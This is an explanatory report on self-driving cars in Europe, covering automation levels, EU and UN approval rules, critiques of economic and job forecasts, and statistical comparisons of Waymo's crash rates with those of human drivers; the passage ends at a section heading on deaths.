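# Self-driving cars on European roads: safety, regulation, liability and vehicle data

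## What a self-driving car is and who decides about it in Europe

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can do all the driving, for at least part of a trip, without a person supervising it. EU lawmakers call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system (ADS). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines driving to include, among other tasks, steering, accelerating and braking, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The definition excludes choosing the destination, for example by entering an address.

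Cars of this kind began carrying passengers in Zagreb in September 2026 with nobody in the driver's seat. Most of what carmakers sell as hands-free driving falls outside the definition, because a person still has to watch the road. Anyone who wants to put an automated vehicle on a European road, or to judge someone who did, has to find out whether it is safe, who may approve it, who may allow it to operate, who pays after a crash and who may use its data. Most of the answers depend on who or what is driving at a given moment.

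### Who watches the road and who takes over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its scale of driving automation in 2014 and revised it in 2021 in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and the levels are easiest to understand by who watches the road while the car moves and who must take over when something goes wrong.

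Up to Level 2, the driver does both. A Level 0 car may warn the driver or help briefly, as automatic emergency braking does, and EU law requires such braking on new cars. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is a common example. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed at the same time while the driver supervises constantly.

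A Level 2 car can look much like a self-driving car to a passenger. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a motorway assistant, due in Germany at the end of 2026, that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and can start overtaking on its own. A fuller version, due in the first half of 2027, will also turn at junctions and stop at traffic lights. Drivers must be ready to take over at all times. *Automomes Fahren*, in the trade magazine Autohaus, classes the system as "Level 2++". The SAE scale has no such level, and the driver's duties are those of Level 2.

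At Level 3 the system watches the road, and the driver may attend to something else but must take the wheel when the system requests it. Simmons & Simmons' legal briefing *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) correctly assigns the monitoring to the system, but a few lines later describes Level 3 as still requiring human supervision, when it only requires a human who is available to take over. SAE International also saw a need for clearer wording around Level 3, and its *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a sharper line between Levels 3 and 4 as the main change in that year's revision.

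The market for Level 3 cars has also shrunk. The first Level 3 system, for slow motorway traffic, went on sale in Europe in 2021, according to the European Commission's *Status of progress on Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility in Europe* (2024). *Expected impact of the deployment of Automated Vehicles in the EU* (Botsch and Huber, 2026) reports that BMW and Mercedes-Benz are shifting their focus back to Level 2, and suggests that high costs and narrow conditions of use may have left few willing buyers. General Motors plans to introduce its eyes-off system in a 2028 Cadillac, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026). Volkswagen's permission in the Chinese city of Hefei covers only trials, according to *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (Vimal, 2026). The best current example is therefore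 also in China, where the industry ministry issued permits in late 2025 for two Level 3 passenger cars on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

A Level 4 system needs no human to take over, as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for. The European example is a robotaxi (a taxi with no human driver on board) in Zagreb, run by the Croatian company Verne with software from China's Pony.ai and bookings through Uber. *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (Popa, 2026) dates the first fully driverless passenger rides to September 2026. A safety operator still sat behind the wheel in August, and the first driverless cars carried only invited passengers, according to Avto-magazin.si's *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026). By mid-October, Euronews' *Look, no hands* (2026) described the service as up and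 running, but it is unclear whether the public could book a driverless car by then.

A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere, in all conditions, with no human needed. No such car exists. Commission staff called Level 5 a distant possibility in 2024, and in November 2026 Autohaus still expected even privately owned autonomous cars to take a while.

### One trip through a car park

Automated valet parking is a Level 4 service that first ran in Germany in 2022. The European Commission set detailed requirements for it in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

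The operational design domain (ODD) of a self-driving system is the set of circumstances in which its maker designed it to work. For a car that parks itself in an airport car park after the driver gets out and taps a button on her phone, the ODD includes the layout of the car park, with its ramps and tight curves, and a maximum speed of 30 km/h. It also requires the car to be in a permitted starting place and, if the maker has ruled out occupants, to have no person or animal inside. The system must check that the conditions for driving hold before the car moves. For a robotaxi, the ODD might be certain districts, certain hours and no heavy snow.

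A child steps out from behind a pillar as the car drives down a ramp. The car brakes, waits until the path is clear and continues. This is normal operation, because responding to people is part of the driving task. Later, the positioning signal drifts and the car briefly appears to be outside the car park. If the system then confirms that the car is inside, the trip may continue.

If the car then scrapes a wall and its sensors register damage, the system must stop driving and a fallback must take over. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback itself through a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which here means bringing the car to a stable stop. A person can then switch to manual mode and drive the car away.

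If the same kind of failure happened at Level 3 on a motorway, the driver would be the first fallback. The system would issue a takeover request, and the car would make its minimal-risk manoeuvre only if the driver did not respond. In a Level 2 car, the driver is the fallback from the start and may get no request.

Stopping reduces the risk of a crash, but a car stopped on a ramp still obstructs other traffic. The Commission's 2022 rules let a human operator, on board or at a remote desk, ask the system to move the halted car to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The system does the driving throughout, and neither an on-board operator nor staff in a robotaxi company's control room may drive the car themselves.

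The maker sets the limits of the ODD. A narrow ODD is easier to test and prove safe, but it is less useful to the buyer, which fits Botsch and Huber's guess about why Level 3 sold poorly.

### How the software drives

A self-driving car uses sensors to detect its surroundings. The new Mercedes system has ten cameras, five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors. Cameras read signs and lane markings, radar measures distance and speed, and ultrasound detects objects within a few metres of the car. The American robotaxi company Waymo also uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

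What happens next depends on the design. The older, modular design divides the work into four steps. When a pedestrian approaches a zebra crossing, for example, perception software finds a shape in the sensor data and labels it a pedestrian. Prediction software estimates that she will step onto the road in about two seconds. Planning software computes a manoeuvre, in this case slowing to a stop before the line, and control software turns that plan into brake pressure. Waymo has built its fleets this way for more than a decade.

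In the other design, called end-to-end, one neural network (a program that engineers train on examples rather than write out as rules) turns raw sensor data into driving decisions. Researchers first controlled a vehicle with a neural network in 1989, and the chipmaker NVIDIA revived interest in the idea with a road demonstration in 2016. Tesla is now its most prominent user, and the British company Wayve also builds on it. Because engineers train the whole system towards a single goal, no information is lost between modules and small errors do not build up from one module to the next. Engineers also have far fewer rules to write by hand.

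When a car with a modular design fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can check the record of each step, including whether the perception software detected her and whether the prediction software expected her to step out. They eventually find the step that went wrong, and they can repair and retest that part. An end-to-end network has no such record of separate steps. Botsch and Huber call it nearly impossible to trace a given failure to a single cause, which makes traditional safety standards such as ISO 26262, the industry's norm for faults in vehicle electronics, hard to satisfy. Retraining the network to correct one mistake can also change how the car behaves in other situations, so in principle the testing has to start again.

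The distinction between modular and end-to-end systems is less clear in practice. Modular systems also use neural networks for perception and prediction, and these are hard to interpret too, while Waymo's EMMA research project handles perception and planning in one model. Examiners can test an end-to-end system on a track, in simulation and on the road, and judge what the car does without knowing why. But without knowing why, they cannot reason from the scenarios they tested to those they did not, which matters most when the system drives without human supervision.

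### Approving the vehicle, and allowing it on the road

European law separates two decisions, the first of which concerns the vehicle. Before a carmaker may sell a new model, a public authority must certify that it meets the common technical rules. This is called type-approval, and one EU approval is generally valid in all member states. The EU has adopted United Nations regulations for driver assistance and Level 3, and the Commission wrote its own rules for Level 4 in 2022.

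The second decision, how the vehicles may be used, belongs to the member states because they control traffic law. The Commission's 2022 regulation expressly leaves them the right to regulate the circulation of fully automated vehicles. Germany and France already allow Level 4 services in defined areas or on defined routes, while Italy has so far allowed only tests. A carmaker can therefore hold a valid European certificate for a vehicle that is allowed almost nowhere. Botsch and Huber regard this gap as one of the main obstacles to cross-border services and suggest a European agency, modelled on the one for railways, to coordinate national permissions.

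The United States also regulates vehicles separately from their use. The federal government sets vehicle safety standards, and the states regulate operation. More than 35 states now have laws on automated vehicles. Unlike in Europe, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, and no authority has to approve them before sale. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate and press for recalls afterwards. A European authority sees the evidence earlier and carries more of the blame if it judges badly.

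### The bodies that decide

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes vehicle laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopt them. They adopted the General Safety Regulation in 2019, leaving the technical detail to the Commission. A committee of member-state representatives, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, must give its opinion on each of the Commission's drafts. In March 2026, with the committee's backing, the Commission opened the way to unlimited production of cars with automated valet parking. Other Level 4 vehicles, including robotaxis, remained limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

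Members of the Parliament draw on their own research service, EPRS, and on STOA, a science and technology panel that commissions studies from outside experts. Botsch and Huber, professors at the technical university in Ingolstadt, wrote their study for STOA. Such studies inform members but are not binding.

Many of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva that dates from 1952 and meets three times a year. Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN* describes it as a gathering of countries, carmakers and technology companies. A working party called GRVA drafts the rules on automated driving, and the forum votes on them. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, with support from the EU, Britain, China, Japan,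 Canada and the United States, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

That broad support covers two legal instruments. One is a UN regulation for countries that use type-approval. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering everything from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries. The other is a global technical regulation, which is the route for the United States. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that it takes effect in a country only after that country's own rulemaking. Reports probably give different dates because there are two instruments. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

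National authorities approve the vehicles. The best known in this field are the Dutch vehicle authority (RDW) and Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). A carmaker needs only one national authority to grant an EU approval, so one authority's decision can give it access to the whole single market. Some authorities have further tasks under national law. For example, the RDW handles applications for Dutch road experiments in which the driver sits outside the vehicle, though the minister issues the permit.

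In the table below, "responsibility" means doing the driving and dealing with a failure. Who pays or faces punishment after a crash depends largely on national law.

| Level | Who is responsible while driving | Main EU rule | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | General Safety Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The driver | General vehicle approval, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 | Adaptive cruise control |
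| 2 | The driver, who must supervise throughout | UN Regulation 171 | Mercedes-Benz hands-free motorway assistant |
| 3 | The system; the driver after a takeover request | UN Regulation 157 | Two Chinese passenger cars, on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing |
| 4 | The system, including the fallback, within its ODD | Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Verne robotaxi in Zagreb |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | No rules yet for series production | None |

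## Weighing forecasts of benefits, costs and speed of adoption

Governments and companies often justify spending on self-driving cars with forecasts of lives saved, money earned and jobs created, usually for a date about ten years away. Some of those dates have passed. Anyone basing policy on the remaining forecasts needs to test them first, mainly by finding the assumption that most affects the result and changing it.

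### From human error to fewer crashes

Many safety forecasts start from the claim that human error causes 90% or more of road crashes. The European Commission (2016) used it in a discussion paper to argue that automation could greatly reduce road deaths. The news site EU Reporter put the share at about 95% in 2019, and Botsch and Huber repeat "more than 90%" at the start of their 2026 study for STOA.

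Even if human error plays a part in 90% of crashes, removing the driver would not necessarily prevent 90% of them. Crashes tend to have several causes. If a driver takes a wet bend too fast on worn tyres, an investigator can fairly record human error without having shown that an automated car would have stayed on the road. The mistake may also be made by someone outside the automated car, such as a cyclist who runs a red light. A count of human errors also leaves out the mistakes automated cars make and the crashes that people prevent every day by noticing something odd and slowing down.

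If error plays a part in 90% of crashes, automated cars would avoid half of those, and automated cars make up 10% of traffic, there would be about 4.5% fewer crashes (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045). According to EU Reporter, 25,300 people died on EU roads in 2017. If deaths fell in line with crashes, a 4.5% cut would save about 1,140 lives a year, while a 90% cut would save nearly 22,800. Even the smaller saving would be a good result, but a minister should compare it with what the same money could do in crash barriers, speed enforcement or automatic braking.

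The automated share of traffic limits the result more than anything else. Even if the cars avoided every crash that involved human error, the reduction in this example would be only 9%. The type of traffic also matters, since robotaxis that stay in city centres do little to reduce deaths on country roads. The assumption that the cars avoid half the crashes is a guess, but measured crash rates, such as those for Waymo's driverless cars, can replace it where the cars already drive.

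### How fast the cars arrive

Self-driving cars are a long way from making up even 10% of traffic. If a country replaces 4% of its cars each year, roughly the EU's pace, and one new car in ten can drive itself, the automated share of the fleet grows by 0.4 percentage points a year and takes 25 years to reach 10%. Robotaxis could shorten that, because each one covers far more kilometres than a private car, but the EU's yearly cap of 1,500 vehicles per type still applies to them.

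*Self-piloted cars*, an early study for the Parliament's transport committee, was cautious about timing. Roberta Frisoni (2016) presented it for the consultancy Steer Davies Gleave. Her team reviewed the technology and research projects of the time and sketched likely paths, without modelling the economy. They expected Levels 2 to 4 to arrive step by step over 20 years and large-scale full automation to take longer, though restricted uses could come earlier. Frisoni also used the 90% figure, but added that nobody had yet demonstrated how safe the systems were and that the benefit would depend on how quickly they spread through the fleet.

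The forecast has held up well after ten years. Level 2 automation is common, Level 4 operates in a few places and Level 5 does not exist. But the forecast's time ranges were so wide that it was hard to get wrong.

MEPs were more hopeful two years later. The European Parliament's *Report on autonomous driving in European transport* (2018), drafted as the motion for a 2019 resolution, predicted that autonomous vehicles would start rolling out in 2020. It also cited a Commission forecast that by 2025 the market for automated and connected vehicles would bring in more than €620 billion for the EU's car industry and €180 billion for its electronics sector.

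It is difficult to say whether the forecast for 2025 failed, because the text does not specify whether the sums are annual or cumulative, or how much of the money carmakers would have earned anyway. The forecast also includes "connected" vehicles, and most new cars now have a mobile connection, so a broad count could reach €620 billion even if no car drove itself. If only self-driving cars count, the forecast was far too high. At an illustrative price of €100,000 per vehicle, a Level 4 type that sells the maximum 1,500 a year earns €150 million, so reaching €620 billion in a year would take more than 4,000 such types.

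EU Reporter also described the €620 billion in revenues as "profits". Revenues include the money carmakers spend on steel, parts and wages, so the change greatly inflated the claim.

In *Supporting autonomous vehicles and innovation in the EU automotive sector*, the MEP Pierfrancesco Maran (2025) cited a newer official forecast, from an EU action plan, that autonomous vehicles will generate €400 billion of added value worldwide by 2035. Added value is what remains of a firm's revenue after it has paid its suppliers, so this figure is not directly comparable with the older one. The newer forecast is also for a date ten years later and, unlike the older one, covers the whole world.

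Actual use and investment are much smaller than the forecasts. In November 2025 Baidu's Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, reported a lifetime total of more than 240 million kilometres and millions of paid rides across more than 22 cities. At 12,000 kilometres per car per year, 20,000 ordinary cars drive that distance in one year. The driverless rides in Zagreb began only a few months ago. Botsch and Huber cite figures from the consultancy Oliver Wyman showing that connected and self-driving vehicles attracted $10 billion of investment in the Americas, $6.6 billion in Asia and $1.5 billion in Europe in 2024. Europe's share was about 8% of the total.

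### The 2021 estimate of what missing EU rules cost

The largest EU figures come from an EPRS report on the "cost of non-Europe", the Parliament's term for what the EU loses by not acting together. In *Artificial Intelligence in road transport*, Evas and Heflich (2021) estimated that without further EU action on liability and user trust, the EU would miss out on €231–275 billion of GDP in 2030 and 5.2–6.1 million jobs.

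The numbers come from an annex by outside researchers, Batura, Regeczi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in road transport*. They used a computable general equilibrium model, which describes households, firms, government and foreign trade with a set of equations and solves for the prices at which supply matches demand. They then changed some of the inputs and compared the new simulated economy with the original one.

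Batura and colleagues compared two reforms with a baseline of no further EU action. One reform would make manufacturers strictly liable, extend product liability to software and require manufacturers to insure themselves. The larger package would add duties to explain automated decisions, mandatory cybersecurity certification and stricter data rules. The table shows the model's inputs for each reform and its results for 2030.

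| | Liability reform | Liability reform plus trust and data rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed change in demand for vehicles | 0% | 0% |
| Assumed change in demand for transport services | +30% | +33.18% |
| Assumed rise in carmakers' insurance and compliance costs | 10% | 15% |
| Assumed time savings | 10% | 11.75% |
| Resulting GDP | +1.49% (€231 billion) | +1.77% (€275 billion) |
| Resulting employment | +2.48% (5.2 million) | +2.94% (6.1 million) |

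Most of the result depends on the assumptions about transport demand and time savings. The assumed 30% rise in demand is at the low end of the estimates Batura and colleagues consulted, some of which exceed 100%, and they call it conservative. But those estimates cover the effects of widespread automated vehicles at dates between 2030 and 2050, while Batura and colleagues placed the whole increase in 2030 and credited it to the liability reform. A liability law might speed up adoption, but it cannot by itself put millions of working Level 4 cars on the road.

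The time savings come from a 2015 McKinsey estimate that self-driving cars could free up to 50 minutes a day for their users. The team divided this by a nine-hour day of work and commuting and rounded the result to 10%. Because the model uses a single household to represent the whole population, including people who take the train to work, it applies the maximum saving for users of self-driving cars as an average for everyone.

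The 10% enters the model as a lower burden of working, so people choose to work more. This explains why employment grows faster than GDP in the results. Output per worker is about 1% lower than in the baseline, which is strange for a technology meant to raise productivity.

Batura and colleagues tested the sensitivity of their forecast to insurance costs alone. When these costs rose by 5%, 10% or 15%, the GDP gain in 2030 was 1.49%, 1.49% or 1.48% respectively, which shows only that insurance costs have little effect in this model. Testing transport demand and time savings in the same way would have been far more useful.

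The job numbers also look too high. The extra jobs in the forecast are spread across the economy, but together they nearly equal the entire workforce of the EU transport sector, which was about 6.2 million people in 2023, according to the OECD. The simulation also assumes the reform began in 2020, but the EU's revised product liability law was due to roll out only in late 2026, according to ERTICO, a European organisation that promotes intelligent transport systems. The report is still useful for its argument that unclear liability discourages investors and buyers, which does not depend on the €231 billion forecast.

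A recent industry forecast is much more modest. PAVE's *Impacts of Automated Ridehailing Services in the EU* reports that self-driving ride-hailing could add €17.7 billion to the EU economy and support nearly 474,000 jobs by 2050. The consultancies Steer and Fourth Economy produced the estimate for Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies. Its scope is narrower than that of the EPRS report because it leaves out private cars and freight, but the gain is about a thirteenth as large and comes 20 years later. Jobs "supported" is also a looser measure than jobs created, since it often includes jobs at suppliers. Readers would also need to know whether the total subtracts the jobs that taxi drivers lose.

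### Extra traffic and public transport

In the EPRS model, a 30% rise in demand for transport adds to GDP, but it could also worsen congestion in cities. People travel more when travel becomes cheaper or less tiring. A commuter who can work or sleep in the car may accept a longer drive, and a robotaxi adds empty kilometres on the way to its next passenger. The household equations that Batura and colleagues describe cover consumption, work and savings but have no term for time lost in traffic jams.

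Extra traffic can also cancel the safety gain. In the earlier example, crashes fell by 4.5%. If total traffic then grew by 5% and crashes grew in proportion, the number of crashes would be 0.955 × 1.05 = 1.003 times the original. Frisoni warned in 2016 that extra demand could similarly offset the reductions in congestion and emissions from better use of road space.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, analysed automation, connectivity, low-carbon technology and vehicle sharing together in its 2019 report on the future of road transport. It concluded that without the right policies, these technologies could make things worse for most people in most cities. The forecast is conditional, so a city can change the outcome by introducing road pricing or giving priority to shared vehicles.

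Later work by the Joint Research Centre makes such conditions explicit. Connected Automated Driving's *Socio-economic impacts of automated vehicles deployment in European Union* (2025) summarises a study that covers slow, medium and fast deployment, with and without shared Level 4 and 5 vehicles, under different assumptions about how people change their travel. A range of results under stated conditions is harder to quote than one large sum, but more useful for planning a bus network.

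The effect on public transport depends largely on who runs the service. A commercial robotaxi company has good reason to start in densely populated areas, where buses and trams often already run. ERTICO argues that public-led services and partnerships produce better results for society, and that many of the most valuable uses, especially in thinly populated areas, are not the most profitable. Its account of the April 2026 STOA workshop refers to evidence for this but gives no figures, and ERTICO has an interest in publicly supported projects. Its economic reasoning is still sound. A village shuttle that cannot cover its costs with a driver may need less subsidy if it is automated, but someone still has to pay for the vehicle, the remote staff and the maintenance.

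### Driving jobs

Forecasts differ on whether driving jobs will grow or shrink. In the EPRS model, the liability reform alone adds about 511,000 land transport jobs by 2030, because demand rises and the model does not assume that automation replaces any drivers. The European Commission's 2018 Joint Research Centre study, *An analysis of possible socio-economic effects of a Cooperative, Connected and Automated Mobility*, predicts that professional drivers will move towards more technical roles and that some of their jobs will disappear in the long term.

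Freight operators have a strong incentive to replace drivers because labour makes up 42% of the sector's total transport costs, according to the European Environment Agency. If automation halved labour costs, total costs would fall by about a fifth, before counting the cost of sensors and remote supervision. Cheaper freight would probably increase demand, which would create some work in warehouses and control rooms.

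Supporters answer that Europe already lacks drivers. In *The future of automated vehicles in the EU* (2026), an interview by the European Parliament's science-media hub (ESMH), Botsch said the technology could directly solve the shortage. Automation can relieve a shortage at one time and cause job losses at another, depending on how fast it spreads. If each year 3% of drivers retire and automated lorries take over 2% of the work, nobody has to lose a job and firms still need to recruit. If the lorries take over 8%, dismissals are likely. Forecasts for 2050 therefore need yearly figures as well as a final one. They also need regional detail, because an automated motorway route between two depots does not help a bus company that lacks drivers in another region.

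### Three scenarios and twelve interviews

In their STOA study, which the Parliament published as PE 774.754, Botsch and Huber described three possible futures for the next 10 to 15 years and used them to test policy options, rather than calculating a sum. They completed the manuscript in February 2026 and revised it in June.

In the first scenario, European Leadership, the EU has consistent rules and strong companies by the mid-2030s, and it exports the technology. Automated shuttles improve rural connections, and with retraining, employment stays stable or grows. In the middle scenario, Selective Strengths and Dependencies, Europe is good at safety testing and system integration but buys advanced AI chips and much of the software abroad. Vehicles can cross borders with extra paperwork, and some cities get automated buses while others cannot afford them. In the last scenario, External Dependence,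 Europe mainly adapts imported systems. Its firms do lower-margin work such as maintenance and fleet operation, and transport authorities buy closed packages they can barely customise.

These are inputs to the analysis. Botsch and Huber assume a stable job market in the first scenario, for example, and offer no calculation for it. Their annex describes the scenarios as possible extremes for stress-testing policies.

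They then asked twelve experts which scenario was most likely. Nine chose the middle one, two placed Europe between the middle scenario and dependence, and one placed it between the middle scenario and leadership. Huber told ESMH that the leadership scenario "might not be realistic".

Nine out of twelve is a large majority, but of a very small sample. Even if the twelve were a random sample of European experts, the result would be consistent with true support anywhere between about 43% and 95%. Botsch and Huber selected them, so the sample was not random. Ten agreed to be named, including independent consultants, professors in Milan and Turin, an adviser to the Dutch transport ministry, a representative of Germany's technical inspection bodies and a Commission official. None of them appears on behalf of a robotaxi operator, a drivers' union or a passenger group. Several work in safety or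 regulation, the fields in which the interviewees say Europe is strongest. They may well be right, but people tend to rate their own field highly.

The choice of scenarios probably also pushed most experts towards the middle one. It resembles the present, with good engineering and regulation and imported AI hardware, while the other two describe extremes.

The average scores need similar care. The study gives a mean of 1.9 for the most likely scenario, but counting each in-between answer as a half gives 2.04, so Botsch and Huber must have coded some answers differently. With twelve people, that coding choice can move the average from one side of the middle to the other.

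Interviews with twelve well-chosen people can show that an argument exists and where informed people disagree, but not how likely a scenario is. One anonymous expert with long experience in the car industry, recently in China, warned that Europe cannot keep writing good rules for systems it no longer knows how to build. Opinions split on flexible legislation, which scored 3.1 out of 5. Some feared that it would weaken safety and trust, while others wanted limited trials under relaxed rules. There was near agreement on a harmonised EU framework, which had a mean score of 4.8.

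### Four policy options

Botsch and Huber assessed two options for legislation and two for research, each against all three scenarios. They added their own opinion in separate notes.

| Option | If Europe leads | If Europe has selective strengths | If Europe is dependent | Botsch and Huber's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common EU framework with coordinated national rules | Pioneering countries try out ideas that later become EU standards | Especially valuable, but needs minimum standards | Keeps rules aligned, does little about dependence | The present mix of EU approval and national permission works for Europe's varied traffic |
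| Protection for selected critical technologies | Steadies domestic firms, but could slow cooperation if too broad | Gives firms time to catch up if well targeted | Risks isolation without rebuilding an industry | Partly justified if automated vehicles count as critical infrastructure |
| Research across many countries with coordinated funding | Adds expertise | Strengthens niches | Preserves basic skills | May be too slow on its own for global competition |
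| A few centres of excellence plus a research network | Combines scale with broad participation | Reduces some dependence | Offers modest resilience | Effective in the long term, once Europe knows which skills it needs |

Botsch and Huber did not estimate what any of these options would cost or how soon it would work, so the table can help rule out poor fits but cannot rank the options by value for money. The clearest case is protection, which might help a country that already has capable firms but would mostly delay services in one that has none. No interviewee called for comprehensive protectionism, although two worried about relying too heavily on foreign suppliers.

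Botsch and Huber's interviews with twelve experts support the research options less strongly than the study's conclusions suggest. They report that experts generally favoured centres of excellence combined with a network, and seven of the twelve leaned towards this option. But its mean score was only 3.1 out of 5, the same as for flexible legislation, on which they describe the experts as divided. Two interviewees worried about coordination, and another thought large centres suit technology close to market better than early research.

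The study suggests a European agency to coordinate national permissions, but the legislative options leave it out. Botsch and Huber's note defends the current division of powers. The two positions are compatible if the agency only coordinates, but an MEP would want to know how much power it should have over a country that refuses to recognise another's permission.

Two of the options, protecting critical technologies and building research centres around them, also require Europe to decide which technologies are critical. No such list exists yet, and Botsch told ESMH that this is difficult to define and needs more focused studies.

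## Measuring whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars crash about a third as often as human drivers in the same cities, by the best independent estimate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (80 million km) that the cars drove between 2021 and 2024 with no human at the wheel. All three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Their measured rate can replace the earlier guess that automated cars avoid half of all crashes. But it covers one company in four American cities, and producing it took a lot of sorting because robotaxi operators and ordinary drivers report crashes under very different rules.

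### Which crashes count

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required operators to report crashes that involve automated driving. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact, and one operator reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or more than roughly $1,000 in damage, and many don't report it even then. About half of all human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Comparing the raw counts therefore makes robotaxis look far worse than they are.

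One correction is to raise the count of human drivers' crashes. If the police learn of only 68% of injury crashes, dividing their figure by 0.68 makes it 47% larger. Waymo adjusts its injury figures for human drivers this way. Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the count of robotaxi crashes. They read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, leaving aside the cost of exposed sensors. The 1,692 filings from all operators covered 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, which were not real crashes, happened off public roads or had a human driving. Of the remaining 736, they judged 159 (22%) to be certainly or possibly serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of the 159.

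The method depends on judgement, but it can be checked against the federal files. These record police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers called reportable and in only 16% of those they called too minor. Since the files record no police involvement in about a third of the "reportable" crashes, the researchers probably counted more crashes against Waymo than a human driver's record would contain.

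Towing can be a misleading sign of crash severity because operators collect an automated car that cannot resume driving itself, however minor the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in the federal files in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Damage alone would not produce this pattern, since automated cars are usually the ones that get hit, often while standing still. Counting every tow as a serious crash makes robotaxis appear to have a problem with reversing, but this disappears when only the other party's tows are counted.

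Human and robotaxi crash rates also need to use the same unit. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has crashed at the same rate as those drivers, but it looks twice as bad if the human figure counts crashes and the robotaxi figure counts vehicles. In the United States in 2022, the police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a robotaxi fleet.

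### Distance, roads and places

A crash count means little without the distance driven, because a larger fleet has more chances to crash. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about US federal crash reports, which are useful for monitoring incidents but cannot by themselves show that one system is safer than another. American operators must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates.

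The human benchmark should come from similar roads. Waymo's cars did not use motorways during the IIHS study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed motorways from both the human crashes and the human mileage. Even so, nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, which suggests that the cars may drive more at night, when crash rates are higher. Nobody can correct for these differences without human mileage broken down by hour and speed limit.

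Location affects the comparison even more. Waymo starts from police data for the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which are often dense and have high crash rates. With this weighting and the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area without either adjustment and got 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo's method better matches where its cars drive, but it also increases the company's advantage. Its cars' injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 76% lower in the IIHS data.

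### A ratio and its interval

In the IIHS comparison, Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo vehicles therefore had 68% fewer crashes per mile, a rate ratio of 0.32.

The count of 64 crashes could have been slightly higher or lower by chance. If crashes occur at random at a steady rate, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/64 + 1/900,509) = 0.125. Multiplying by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives 0.245, and e^0.245 = 1.28. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.28 gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.40, which means Waymo's cars had 60% to 75% fewer crashes. This interval accounts only for chance.

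Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 64 Waymo crashes, since the human count is very large. The uncertainty grows quickly when the data is split by city. In San Francisco, the same calculation with 25 Waymo crashes gives a rate 35% lower than the human one, with an interval from about 4% to 56%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it is based on two crashes.

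The newest totals come from Waymo itself, which had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The shortcut above is unreliable with so few events, so an exact Poisson calculation is better. Three observed crashes are consistent with a true average of between 0.62 and 8.77, which is 1% to 15% of 58, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

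Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77, a reduction with a confidence interval of 79% to 85%. That interval accounts only for chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark falls to 2.56 and the reduction to 74%, which is outside the interval. The choice of benchmark now matters more than the number of miles driven.

### Deaths need far more driving

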